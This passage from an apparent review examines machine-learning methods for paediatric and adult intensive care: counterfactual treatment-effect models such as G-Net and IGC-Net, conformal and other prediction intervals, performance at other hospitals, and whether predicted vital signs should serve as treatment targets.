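Bica, Jordon and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations*, train a counterfactual recurrent network without weighting the data. An LSTM summarises the patient's history, and two small networks take this summary as input. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts which treatment staff gave. Training adjusts the LSTM to make the first network more accurate and the second less accurate. The aim is a summary that helps predict the outcome but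 is unrelated to the choice of treatment.

When the doctors' choices depended most strongly on tumour size, this cut the error on the simulated tumours by 48 per cent compared with the same network without the guessing part. When treatment was random, the two had similar errors, as expected. Bica and colleagues also used records of 3,487 intensive care patients on antibiotics from MIMIC-III. Their network predicted the white cell count a day ahead with an RMSE of 2.68, compared with 2.84 for R-MSN. That test covers only treatments the patients received, so it addresses the first question. The paper acknowledges that the record has no counterfactual outcomes.

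Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, argue that this approach doesn't correct for confounding and would stay biased even with unlimited data. The example with the 200 patients shows how that can happen. Whether the pressure is falling predicts the treatment very well, so a summary that hides the treatment has to leave it out. Without it, the model can't tell the patients who gained 8 mm Hg from those who lost 7, and it again compares −5.5 with −1.5. In practice the network balances hiding the treatment against predicting the outcome and keeps part of the information, which may be why it still did well on the tumours.

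### G-Net, step by step

*G-Net* (Li, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called g-computation to simulate the patient's future under a chosen treatment plan. Weighting and hiding, by contrast, are both meant to change the mix of patients.

Planning several doses ahead requires more than an accurate forecast. Suppose 100 patients each have a mean arterial pressure of 58 mm Hg, and all have their dose raised now. An hour later, pressure has risen to 68 in 50 patients and is still 58 in the other 50. Staff raise the dose again in 5 of the patients whose pressure rose and 45 of those whose pressure did not. This second increase raises pressure by 5 mm Hg.

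What would the average be if everyone got both increases? Half would reach 73 and half 63, so the answer is 68. But the patients in the record who got both are mostly those who responded badly to the first, and their average is

(5 × 73 + 45 × 63) / 50 = 64 mm Hg

Matching patients on their condition at the start wouldn't help, because all 100 began the same. Matching them on the pressure after the first dose would, but nobody knows that value when the plan is made. G-Net fills it in by simulation:

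1. Read the patient's record up to now, and use the plan to set the first dose.
2. Let the LSTMs predict the next value of every variable, given the record and that dose.
3. Add to each predicted measurement a random error, drawn from the errors the network made on patients held out of training.
4. Treat the result as if staff had charted it, and use the plan to set the next dose.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the forecast.
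6. Run the whole simulation many times (Li and colleagues used 100) and average the results.

In the example, about half the runs pass through 68 and half through 58, and the average after the second increase is 68, which is correct. The plan can also be a rule that reacts to the patient, though R-MSN can't handle such rules. Under the rule "raise the dose again only if the pressure is below 65", the runs at 68 stay there and the runs at 58 rise to 63, so the average is 65.5.

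Without the random errors in step 3, every run would pass through 63, the average of 68 and 58. The rule would then raise the dose every time, and the forecast would be 68, which is 2.5 too high. For a fixed plan, leaving out the errors makes the forecast wrong only if the response isn't a straight line. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026), which carries average predictions forward and handles only fixed plans.

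### The assumptions

G-Net, R-MSN and the counterfactual recurrent network all depend on the same three assumptions.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one the planned treatment would produce. If the chart shows a dose of 0.1, the pump must have delivered 0.1. Pham and colleagues' comparison of charts with infusion pumps is a reason to doubt this in some intensive care units.

Sequential exchangeability means that the record contains every reason for a treatment that also affects the outcome. Records of fluid are likely to be incomplete. Fronda and colleagues note that children usually get fluid before vasoactive drugs, and that their data lacked detail on it. If a nurse gives an uncharted dose of fluid while raising the noradrenaline, the model attributes the whole rise in blood pressure to the drug. A doctor's impression that a child looks sicker than the measurements suggest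 is also likely to be missing, and is harder to record.

How often staff take measurements can be a third confounder, since they tend to measure sicker patients more often (*Evaluating the impact of longitudinal treatment strategies*, 2026).

Positivity means that similar patients sometimes got the alternative treatment. Almost no one leaves a mean arterial pressure of 35 mmHg untreated, so the records can't show what would happen without treatment. A network will still predict an outcome by extrapolating from patients with higher pressures.

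Researchers can partly check positivity by counting similar patients on each treatment, but they can't check exchangeability from the record, because it depends on whether the record leaves out reasons for choosing a treatment.

### Testing on simulated patients

Real records don't show what would have happened under a different treatment, so Li and colleagues tested G-Net on patients simulated with CVSim, a set of equations for blood flow through six parts of the circulation. They simulated 10,000 patients for 64 time steps each. At every step a patient had a 5 per cent chance of either blood loss or sepsis, which widened the blood vessels. The further mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg and central venous pressure below 10 mm Hg, the more likely the simulated doctors were to give fluid or a drug that raises blood pressure, and the larger the dose.

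Li and colleagues trained G-Net on these patients, then simulated 500 new ones under each of two other treatment plans. Both plans departed from usual care at step 34, one by using a different dosing rule and the other by giving no treatment. G-Net was given the first half of each new record and predicted the rest, and its predictions were compared with the simulated values.

The versions with LSTMs predicted better than a linear version, and the estimated average effect of treatment was close to the true effect for the variables the paper plots. Simulated ranges that should have contained half of the true values contained fewer, so the ranges were too narrow.

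This is a demanding test of the calculation, since the doses both depend on the pressure and change it. It can't test exchangeability, because the simulated doctors used only variables that G-Net was given. G-Net also had 8,000 training patients, all simulated with the same equations.

### Later methods on intensive care records

In *G-Transformer*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced G-Net's LSTMs with Transformers and report lower errors than G-Net on CVSim. They also applied the model to sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, but could score only its forecasts under the treatment that staff gave, because the data contain no outcomes for these patients under other fluid plans.

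IGC-Net, by Hess and colleagues, works backwards from the end of the plan, without simulation. In the two-dose example, it first learns the final pressure after a second increase for each pressure at hour one, which is 73 for patients at 68 and 63 for those at 58. It then applies this to all 100 patients, whatever staff did next, and learns to predict the result from the record at the start. The average is again 68, and the model never has to predict the other variables in the record. Either an LSTM or a Transformer can process the record.

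Chen and colleagues pretrained a Transformer, PICLE-PFN, entirely on simulated datasets, where the true outcome of any treatment plan is known. Given a hospital's records, it makes predictions without further training. The researchers compared it with older methods on semi-synthetic data, which combine real measurements from MIMIC with simulated outcomes so that predictions can be checked against the true outcomes. The table gives RMSEs divided by the standard deviation of the observed outcomes, averaged over 20 datasets with 1,000 training patients each. The Causal Transformer hides the treatment in much the same way as the counterfactual recurrent network.

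| Method | Three treatments, first test | Three treatments, second test | One treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-MSN | 1.242 | 0.830 | 0.786 |
| Counterfactual recurrent network | 1.051 | 0.845 | 0.821 |
| G-Net | 1.333 | 0.984 | 1.127 |
| Causal Transformer | 0.851 | 0.886 | 0.660 |
| IGC-Net | 0.901 | 0.604 | 0.699 |
| PICLE-PFN | 0.958 | 0.603 | 0.583 |

G-Net did worst on all three, with errors about as large as the ordinary spread of the outcomes. Hess and colleagues attribute this to G-Net having to learn how every variable in the record will vary at every future step, which is hard with 27 changing variables and 1,000 patients. Methods that are better in theory don't always do better in practice, though. The Causal Transformer, which Hess and colleagues consider biased, had the lowest error on the first test. With this few patients, a stable method with some bias can be more accurate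 than an erratic one without bias. The errors also varied a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for PICLE-PFN on the first test, so small gaps are weak evidence that one method is better.

Even the lowest error, 0.583 standard deviations, is large for clinical use. If the outcome were a mean pressure with a standard deviation of 12 mm Hg, that error would be 7 mm Hg, almost as large as the effect of the dose increase in the first example.

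Some of these benchmarks are also easier than prediction in real care. *Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation* (2026) notes that in one common design the treatment changes the outcome but none of the other measurements. A real drug changes the heart rate, urine output and lactate, and these influence the next dose. The paper adds five artificial variables that behave this way to make the test more realistic.

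As a sanity check, Chen and colleagues also tested PICLE-PFN on real MIMIC outcomes, forecasting diastolic blood pressure with pressure-raising drugs and ventilation as the treatments. Its error was 0.730 standard deviations two steps ahead and 0.767 five steps ahead, compared with 0.736 and 0.779 for IGC-Net. The difference is tiny, there is no last-value forecast for comparison, and the test again covers only the care that patients received.

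In another experiment, they added a hidden factor that influenced both the simulated treatment and the outcome. As the factor grew stronger, the errors of PICLE-PFN and IGC-Net changed little, while the Causal Transformer's increased. This is encouraging for the strengths they tested, but they point out that it guarantees nothing about real hidden factors, whose strength is unknown.

Real records do allow one check on estimated treatment effects, which is to test a method where the true effect is zero. *Balanced Twins* (2026) takes MIMIC-III patients who received no pressure-raising drugs, sets a fixed start time for an imaginary treatment, and estimates its effect on mean blood pressure. The method's interval included zero and was narrower than those of several other networks. A method that always found no effect would also pass, so a second check is needed where the effect is known and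 isn't zero. Records from a trial that randomly assigned patients to a higher or lower blood pressure target could provide one, because the model's predicted difference between the two groups could be compared with the measured difference.

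## Uncertainty, unusual patients and other hospitals

The errors reported so far are averages over hundreds or thousands of patients. A doctor who sees a predicted discharge heart rate of 110 bpm needs to know how far off it could be for this child. That depends on how closely the child resembles the training patients and on whether the training data came from the same hospital.

### From an average error to a range

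If a model's errors follow the normal bell curve, average zero and have the same spread for every kind of patient, 95 per cent of them lie within 1.96 RMSEs. The best network that Carlin and colleagues trained had an RMSE of 16.4 bpm for heart rate, which gives

1.96 × 16.4 ≈ 32 bpm

A prediction of 110 bpm then means a heart rate somewhere between 78 and 142. That range is 64 bpm wide, compared with 80 for the normal range for ages two to ten in the American resuscitation guidance (60 to 140). The same calculation for the curve based on age alone gives 37 bpm either way, about 5 more than for the network. The network's blood pressure predictions have ranges of about 19 mm Hg either way for systolic and 18 for diastolic.

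Predictions of drug responses are even less certain. Fronda and colleagues' LSTM had an MAE of 9.2 mm Hg for the change in mean pressure after a dopamine titration. If the errors are normally distributed, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE, so 95 per cent of errors fall within roughly 23 mm Hg either way. A predicted rise of 6 mm Hg could then be anything from a fall of 17 to a rise of 29.

Both assumptions behind these ranges are doubtful. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is a rough check on whether the errors follow a bell curve, which would give a ratio of about 1.25. A higher ratio means more very large errors than a bell curve would produce. For heart rate at discharge, the ratio is close to that overall, at 1.27, but it is 1.30 in the sickest quarter of children, 1.33 in sepsis and 1.34 in ARDS. The errors may well be lopsided too, which the ratio can't detect. For a teenager with a predicted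 heart rate of 80 bpm, the range is 48 to 112. Probably few teenagers leave intensive care with a heart rate of 48, but 112 is believable after a big operation.

The spread of errors also differs between children. The RMSE was 17.6 bpm in the sickest quarter and 15.4 in the next, which gives ranges of 34 and 30 bpm either way. The ranges estimated from the MAEs by age are about 28 bpm either way for one- and two-year-olds and 35 for three- and four-year-olds. Individual children must differ more than these groups do, but a single RMSE gives all of them the same range.

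### Quantile regression

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. High coverage is easy to achieve with very wide intervals, such as 0 to 300 bpm for heart rate, so width matters just as much.

Quantile regression trains the network to predict the ends of the interval directly. To predict the 90th percentile, training uses a loss with q = 0.9:

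loss = q × (actual − predicted), if the actual value is higher

loss = (1 − q) × (predicted − actual), if it is lower

Suppose the network predicts 80 mm Hg. If the pressure turns out to be 90, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and if it turns out to be 70, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Raising the prediction by 1 mm Hg lowers the loss by 0.9 for every patient whose pressure is above it and raises it by 0.1 for every patient whose pressure is below it. These changes cancel out when nine patients are below the prediction for each one above, which puts the prediction at the 90th percentile.

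He and Chiang trained their model on this loss for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of five vital signs at once. The band from the 10th to the 90th should contain 80 per cent of the true values. An LSTM can predict the same percentiles with two extra sets of output weights for each vital sign. The band can be asymmetric and vary from patient to patient.

However, the percentiles are fitted to the training patients, and a network that has partly memorised those patients will place the percentiles too close together. Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, point out that the method has no formal guarantee of coverage and tends to do badly on unfamiliar data.

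### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design that start training from different random weights. Suppose five of them predict a child's discharge heart rate as 112, 114, 115, 116 and 118 bpm. The average is 115 and the standard deviation is 2, so an interval of two standard deviations would extend only 4 bpm either way, even though these networks' predictions are typically off by 16 bpm.

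The networks agree because they all learned from the same records and all lack the same information. Their spread shows how far the training data left the answer open, and it leaves out how much children with similar records differ. To include that, each network can also predict the variance of its own errors:

total variance = average predicted variance + variance between the networks

If the average predicted variance is 250, the total is 254 and the 95 per cent interval is 31 bpm either way. For an unusual child, the five predictions might be 95, 105, 120, 130 and 150. The variance between the networks is then 370, the total is 620, and the interval widens to 49 bpm either way. Ensembles are most useful for such children, provided that the networks do disagree about them.

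A faster alternative to training an ensemble is to train one network and leave dropout on when it predicts. Wang and colleagues did this for one of their comparison models, making ten predictions per patient. They note that full ensembles usually give more reliable estimates but take longer to train.

Quantile regression and the bootstrap, which trains on random redraws of the patients, are not dependable without correction. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) tests these and other methods on slow-changing measurements such as the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. Both reached their intended coverage only after a conformal step.

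### Conformal prediction on ten errors

Conformal prediction uses any model's past errors to build an interval around a new prediction. For example, researchers could measure the errors of a network that predicts discharge heart rates on ten children whose data they did not use to train it or choose its settings.

1. Predict each child's heart rate and note the size of the error. In order, the errors are 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 18, 23 and 31 bpm.
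2. Choose the coverage, say 90 per cent.
3. Multiply it by the number of errors plus one, and round up. Here 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10.
4. Take the error with that rank. The tenth smallest is 31.
5. Put that distance on either side of each new prediction. For a child with a prediction of 116 bpm, the interval is 85 to 147.

This rule follows from ranking the errors by size. If the new child is the same kind of patient as the other ten, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. In ten of those places it is no larger than 31, so the coverage is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the network is bad, although a bad network's interval will be very wide.

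With ten errors, the rule picks the ninth-smallest for 80 per cent coverage, which gives an interval of 23 bpm either side of the prediction. For 95 per cent coverage it would need an eleventh error, so the interval is infinitely wide, as You, Ou and colleagues (2026) specify in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. A finite 95 per cent interval needs at least 19 errors.

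Adding one to the number of errors matters in small samples. A standard 90th percentile of the ten errors interpolates between the ninth and tenth and gives 23.8 bpm, which would cover only a little over 9/11, or 82 per cent, of new errors. *pyconformal* (2026) reports the same fault in tests on real series from outside medicine, where interpolated intervals based on ten errors covered about 80 per cent instead of the intended 90.

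The basic method gives every child an interval of the same width. Normalised conformal prediction, which Wang and colleagues describe, first divides each error by an estimate of that patient's uncertainty, such as the total standard deviation from an ensemble. It then ranks these ratios and multiplies the chosen one by the new patient's estimate. If the chosen ratio is 1.8, a child with an estimate of 8 bpm gets an interval of about 14 bpm either way, and a child with an estimate of 20 bpm gets 36 bpm either way.

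### Good coverage on average, poor coverage for the sickest

The conformal guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients are fairly stable and 10 are very sick. An interval that covers 95 per cent of the stable patients and 45 per cent of the sick ones has a coverage of

(90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.45) / 100 = 90%

A study by You and colleagues found a much worse case in predictions of death in hospital. It used 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals and a method that gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, which can contain survival, death, both or neither. With gradient-boosted trees, the set contained the true outcome for 89.5 per cent of all patients, almost exactly the target, but for only 16.1 per cent of those who died. Fewer than 11 per cent of patients died, so the method could nearly reach its target on the survivors alone.

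They fixed this by calibrating separately for each combination of risk and outcome, which raised coverage among the patients who died to 90.8 per cent. But the prediction set then contained both outcomes for 63.7 per cent of all patients, which gives a doctor no indication of whether those patients will live or die. The equivalent for vital signs is an interval that achieves its stated coverage for the sickest patients but is too wide to guide treatment.

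Separate calibration also needs enough patients in each group. The discharge study had 36 training stays by infants under a month old, the group in which the age curve beat both networks. If the share was the same among its 1,419 validation stays, about 12 of them were by such infants. A 90 per cent interval would then depend entirely on the largest of 12 errors, and a 95 per cent interval would be infinite.

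Coverage can hold across groups when there is more data and the question is simple enough. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) gives intervals for length of stay in Swiss intensive care units. Two of its methods had the right coverage both on average and at different values of the input.

Hourly forecasts for the same patient cause another difficulty, because successive errors are similar. If a model makes hourly forecasts for ten patients over a day, and every true value falls inside the interval for nine of them but none does for the tenth, coverage is 90 per cent, yet the tenth patient's doctors have had a misleading interval all day. That patient's condition is likely to be changing quickly, which is also when predictive lag is worst.

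Coverage can also vary within a single long series. In a non-medical example from New South Wales in *conformalForecast* (2026), coverage was close to 90 per cent over the whole period but fluctuated appreciably over a rolling window of 100 intervals. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows mathematically that dependence between observations adds error terms to the guarantee, so coverage can miss its target.

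Dependence between a patient's hourly errors also reduces the effective size of a calibration set, since 500 hourly errors from ten patients are closer to ten independent observations than to 500. Researchers can take one random hour from each patient, and the ranking argument then holds for a random hour of a new patient. Predictions of discharge values mostly avoid the problem because each stay has only one target.

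### Measured coverage and width

In tests on intensive care patients, uncorrected prediction intervals are usually too narrow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, forecast 14 measurements three days ahead in adults from MIMIC-IV. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* describes forecasts of blood inflammation markers, tested on 123 patients.

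| Forecast | Intended coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 measurements, 72 hours ahead | 80% | 65.5% |
| The same, after recalibration | 80% | 81.4% |
| Inflammation markers, linear mixed model | 90% | 63.4% |
| Inflammation markers, LSTM | 90% | 76.8% |
| Inflammation markers, standard Transformer | 90% | 80.4% |
| Inflammation markers, the study's own Transformer | 90% | 87.2% |

The recalibration used held-out patients from the same database and left the network's weights unchanged, so it required little computation. It presumably widened most of the intervals. With only 123 burn patients, chance could easily explain a shortfall of 3 points, but not one of 13.

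Xu and colleagues say that OmniTFT's 10th-to-90th percentile bands for vital signs a few hours ahead are not uniformly calibrated. The upper end of the band for temperature was among the worst calibrated. In several of their examples, the band widened as the forecast went further ahead, as it should.

Few studies give the width of their prediction intervals in units a nurse would use, but readers can estimate it from the average error. He and Chiang's mean absolute error for mean blood pressure over the next six hours was 7.4 mm Hg in their Boston test patients. If the errors were normally distributed, an 80 per cent interval would extend about 12 mm Hg either side of the forecast, and a 95 per cent interval about 18. A forecast of 70 mm Hg would have an 80 per cent interval of 58 to 82, which includes some pressures that need urgent treatment and some that need none.

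### Another hospital

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The discharge study and the drug-response study each used a single hospital, so they don't show how well the networks would work elsewhere. External validation is harder than usual for discharge values, because the second hospital must also record when doctors declare a child fit to leave, and its doctors may make that decision differently.

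Short forecasts are easier to test. Xu and colleagues trained OmniTFT on MIMIC-IV, from one Boston hospital, and then applied it without any changes to older patients from the same hospital and to eICU. These are the MAEs:

| | MIMIC-IV (home) | Older Boston patients | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (bpm) | 4.12 | 6.29 | 6.65 |
| Mean blood pressure (mm Hg) | 5.05 | 6.47 | 4.98 |
| Oxygen saturation (points) | 1.04 | 1.90 | 2.15 |
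| Breathing rate (breaths/min) | 1.72 | 2.75 | 2.28 |
| Temperature (°C) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

In eICU, the heart-rate error was 61 per cent larger than in the original database and the oxygen-saturation error doubled, while the blood-pressure error was unaffected. A larger error could mean that the model transferred badly or that the new patients were harder to predict. Comparing the model with a last-value forecast in each database would distinguish between these explanations.

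An increase of this size would make a prediction interval much too narrow. If a hospital set an 80 per cent interval for heart rate using errors on its own patients, and errors were normally distributed at both hospitals, the same interval would cover only about 57 per cent of the true values at the new hospital, where errors were 61 per cent larger.

A model's average error can improve at a new hospital while its prediction intervals get worse, so the intervals need their own external validation. He and Chiang's mean absolute error fell from 7.4 to 6.2 mm Hg for blood pressure and from 9.0 to 7.2 bpm for pulse at a second medical centre, but their prediction intervals contained a smaller share of the true values there.

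*ICare-DT* provides the best comparison with the last value. The model estimates the probability that a vital sign will cross the training-set average within the next few hours. On test patients from eICU, which supplied its training data, it beat the patient's last measured value in 11 of 12 settings. On 14,211 stays from MIMIC-IV, it beat the last value in one of nine settings and was worse in two. Reading each patient's newer data still improved its predictions in eight of those nine settings. The last value is harder to beat at a new hospital because it involves no training, so it loses nothing when the hospital changes.

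The GRU that Hinrichs and colleagues trained in Berlin remained the best of nine models on American patients, although about 21 per cent of the blood pressures there were missing, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of values in the Berlin data.

Predicted probabilities can also be inaccurate. *TWICE* (2026) reports that its model, which generates a patient's likely future events, gave probabilities of low blood pressure that were off by an average of 7 percentage points in MIMIC-IV, an external database. The strongest conventional model was off by 8 points. For severe acidaemia, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, the average errors were 7 and 17 points.

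Conformal prediction doesn't protect against a change of hospital, since the ranking argument requires similar patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example with five models that detect chronic kidney disease. Four of them met a 90 per cent coverage target on the original data, but coverage for all five fell to between 21 and 25 per cent on a small demonstration sample from MIMIC-IV. This was a stress test with very different patients, so an ordinary move between two intensive care units should reduce coverage less.

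Pooling test patients from many hospitals can hide such failures. If coverage is 84 per cent in one hospital and 96 per cent in another of the same size, the pooled figure is exactly on a 90 per cent target. You and colleagues tried calibrating separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. With logistic regression, this cut the largest coverage gap by 1.9 points in the pooled data, but by about 0.5 points when measured within each hospital. Studies with several hospitals should therefore report coverage for each one.

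### Pooling, refitting and recalibrating

Training on many hospitals should help, because the network can't rely on one hospital's practices. But *ICare-DT* learned from 140,473 stays across eICU's 208 hospitals and still lost its advantage over repeating the last measured value when tested in Boston. Without a version trained on a single hospital, we can't tell whether pooling the hospitals helped, but not enough.

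The other remedy is to refit the model to local data. The *ICare-DT* researchers fine-tuned their model within MIMIC-IV and gave its summary of each patient to a gradient-boosted tree trained on the same hospital's data. The AUC for acute kidney injury rose by 0.0035, and the rise of 0.0010 for low blood pressure could have been due to chance. A hospital with plenty of its own records may therefore gain little from an imported network. The borrowed layer that helped Pappy and colleagues with 455 treatments suggests that an imported network could help more at a hospital with only a few hundred patients.

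Before refitting the network, a hospital can collect the network's errors on its own patients for a few weeks. Subtracting the average error from new predictions corrects a consistent tendency to predict too high or too low. The conformal rule then gives a new interval. With 100 local patients and a 90 per cent target, the true coverage will typically be within about 3 percentage points of the target. If the new interval is too wide to use, the forecast is too weak for that hospital, and recalibrating can't fix that.

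### The same hospital a few years later

A hospital's equipment and charting rules can also change while the network stays the same. A new monitor may read blood pressure 4 mm Hg higher than the old one. A new charting rule may change the gaps between recorded measurements and how old each carried-forward value is.

New treatment guidelines can do more harm, because a network's forecasts reflect the usual care of its training years. If a unit lowers its usual target for mean pressure from 65 to 60 mm Hg, the network's forecasts for patients on vasoactive drugs will be roughly 5 mm Hg too high, and so will its prediction intervals. If the network predicts vital signs at discharge, a policy of sending children to the ward sooner would change the values it is meant to predict.

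The OmniTFT study partly tests the effect of change over time. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues trained the network on Boston patients from 2008 to 2019 and also tested it on patients from 2001 to 2005. In the earlier group, the error was 53 per cent larger for heart rate and 28 per cent larger for blood pressure. The gap in years within one hospital therefore increased the error about as much as a move to other hospitals did, and more for blood pressure. However, the test runs backwards in time, and a hospital needs to know how a network trained on past patients will perform on future ones.

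Most studies can't detect this kind of decline. Carlin and colleagues divided children from 2009 to 2016 at random, and Hinrichs and colleagues did the same with patients from 2012 to 2022, so every test patient was treated in the same period as patients in the training set. Carlin and colleagues could have trained on 2009 to 2014 and tested on the last two years, which would have been closer to real use and needed no extra data.

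Once a network is in use, checking its coverage is a simple way to detect problems. Of the latest 100 children with a 90 per cent interval, about 90 should have discharge values inside it, with a standard deviation of 3. Fewer than 84 would be good reason to investigate. The Los Angeles unit supplied about 860 suitable stays a year, so it could repeat this check with 100 new stays about every six weeks. The interval can be updated more often, because recalculating it doesn't require retraining. In *pyconformal*'s tests, recalibrating after every new observation took less than a tenth of a second for a whole series.

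### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

A simple program can spot some unfamiliar patients from the record alone, such as a child who is younger than almost all the training patients or has a diagnosis with fewer than 20 past cases.

Hospitals also differ in which variables they record. Fracarolli and Riezler compared five databases and found at least one heart rate value in 99 to 100 per cent of stays in each. Albumin, a protein in the blood, was recorded at least once in 83 per cent of stays in Mannheim but 15 per cent in the Swiss database, and body weight in 76 per cent in MIMIC-IV but 6 per cent in the Swiss database. If a network trained on the Mannheim data filled in missing values with the training average, it would treat most Swiss patients as having the average Mannheim albumin level.

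Unusual combinations of values are harder to notice, since each value may be ordinary by itself. Wang and colleagues detect them using reconstruction error. They first train the forecasting network as usual, then train a separate network, the decoder, to reconstruct the original inputs from the forecaster's internal summary. The decoder learns only from the training patients, so it reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly.

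Suppose a patient's heart rate and mean pressure have z-scores of 1.0 and −3.5, and the decoder returns 0.9 and −1.5. The errors are 0.1 and 2.0, so the pressure is the unfamiliar input. Wang and colleagues keep a separate error for each input because an average can hide a large error in one.

To get an interval, they apply the conformal rule only to the held-out cases with the most similar reconstruction errors. They use the nearest 80 of the 1,244 held-out cases, so a 95 per cent interval depends on the 77th smallest error. A common rule of thumb would take the nearest 35, and the interval would then depend on the single largest error.

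The method gave the best intervals for forecasts one to three minutes ahead, in minute-by-minute data from 121 adult intensive care patients. For forecasts one to three hours ahead, in a second set of 2,485 adult patients, it did worse than a version that fits a joint normal distribution to the reconstruction and prediction errors. Each version did better than the normalised conformal comparators on the data that suited it. The charts rescale coverage and width between the best and worst methods, so they show how the methods rank but not the widths in mm Hg. The minute-level result also comes from very few patients, although they supplied thousands of test cases.

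Reconstruction error depends only on what is in the record. Two children may have identical charts even though one has a rare heart defect that none of the variables record. A change in treatment policy may also change outcomes while every input still resembles the training data.

Researchers can check whether any such score works by using it to sort held-out patients from most to least familiar. If the network's predictions for the least familiar tenth have errors no larger than those for the rest, the score is useless as a warning. A tougher check would use a group left out of the network's training, such as the children in the Los Angeles hospital's cardiothoracic unit, where a network trained on the general unit predicted deaths much less well. A good score should flag many of those children before anyone knows their outcomes.

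## Using a predicted value at the bedside

Even when a network predicts vital signs more accurately than the age norm and works in a second hospital, staff have to decide how to use its predictions. They can use a predicted heart rate or blood pressure as a reference, an early warning or a treatment target, and each use needs its own evidence.

### Reference, warning and target

| Use | What staff do with the prediction | What has to be true |
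|---|---|---|
| Reference | Compare the patient's current reading with it | It is closer than the age norm, with an interval narrow enough to pick out unusual readings |
| Early warning | Check or treat the patient sooner | It comes early enough to act on, is right often enough, and adds something to an alarm on the current reading |
| Target | Adjust drugs and fluids until the patient reaches it | Patients steered towards it do better than patients on usual care |

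The least demanding use of a predicted value is as a reference for judging a measured one. For example, a six-year-old might have a heart rate of 150 bpm when the best network in the discharge study predicts 120. The network's prediction interval was about 32 bpm either way, so the child's heart rate is just inside the predicted range of 88 to 152, though it exceeds the upper limit of 140 in American resuscitation guidance. Using the network might spare staff some needless worry here, but with an interval this wide it would detect only very large departures from the prediction. A reading inside the range shows only that children with similar records have been discharged with similar heart rates, not that this child is ready to leave.

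The discharge-acceptable values record what past clinicians accepted, and that isn't enough to make them targets. In a sick child, a fast heart rate may be what keeps enough blood moving. The flow is

heart rate × volume pumped per beat

If a child's heart beats 140 times a minute and pumps 20 mL with each beat, it pumps 2.8 litres of blood a minute. If a doctor used a drug to slow the heart to a predicted 115 bpm, and each beat still pumped 20 mL, the flow would drop by 18 per cent to 2.3 litres a minute. Treating the child's pain or fever might also bring the heart rate down to 115 bpm, but without harm. The prediction doesn't distinguish between these two cases because it gives only the heart rate, not how to reach it.

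Staff can start treating a predicted value as a target without anyone deciding that they should. If the monitor shows the predicted blood pressure as a line beside the measured one, a nurse may well start adjusting the infusion to bring the lines together.

### What happened when trials set a pressure target

The best way to test a target is a trial that randomly assigns patients to different values and has staff aim for them. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* compares three large trials of this kind in adults whose blood vessels had widened, mostly because of sepsis. SEPSISPAM in France and OPTPRESS in Japan both compared a target mean blood pressure of 80 to 85 mm Hg with one of 65 to 70. The British 65 trial compared a target of 60 to 65 mm Hg with usual care in people aged 65 and over.

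None of the trials found that a higher blood pressure target saved lives. According to *Norepinephrine in septic shock*, the higher target in SEPSISPAM did not improve survival overall, though it may have reduced kidney injury in patients with long-standing high blood pressure. The Japanese researchers stopped OPTPRESS early because more patients were dying in the high-target group. The trial enrolled patients aged 65 and over in 29 hospitals, and staff kept to the assigned range for 72 hours or until the patient no longer needed drugs to raise blood pressure, according to *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*. The extra medication that the higher target required, especially vasopressin, may explain the additional deaths.

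In the 65 trial, 41.0 per cent of patients with the lower blood pressure target died within 90 days, compared with 43.8 per cent on usual care (p = 0.154), according to the NHS's *Reduced exposure to vasopressors through permissive hypotension to reduce mortality*. With 2,463 patients analysed, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points fewer deaths with the lower target to 1 point more. The lower target could therefore reduce deaths, and it is unlikely to increase them by much.

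A blood pressure target predicted for each patient might help even if a single target for everyone does not. If a higher pressure prevented four deaths per hundred in patients who are used to high pressure and caused four per hundred in an equal number of others, a trial that mixed the two groups would show no overall difference in deaths. The kidney result in SEPSISPAM hints at such differences between patients, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a subgroup.

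Researchers are now testing personal blood pressure targets directly, without a network. *A pilot multicenter randomized controlled trial on individualized blood pressure targets* (Panwar, McNicholas and colleagues, 2025) compared such targets with standard care in patients with shock. The pilot is about relative hypotension, a pressure that is low for this patient even if it would be acceptable in someone else. *REACT SHOCK trial protocol and analysis plan* (Panwar, Gibberd and colleagues, October 2025) describes the larger trial. In abdominal surgery, individualised circulatory treatment apparently brings no advantage, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Bauchchirurgie* (2026), a news report of 25 November. Surgical patients differ from patients in shock, so this doesn't settle the matter for intensive care.

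### Trials in children

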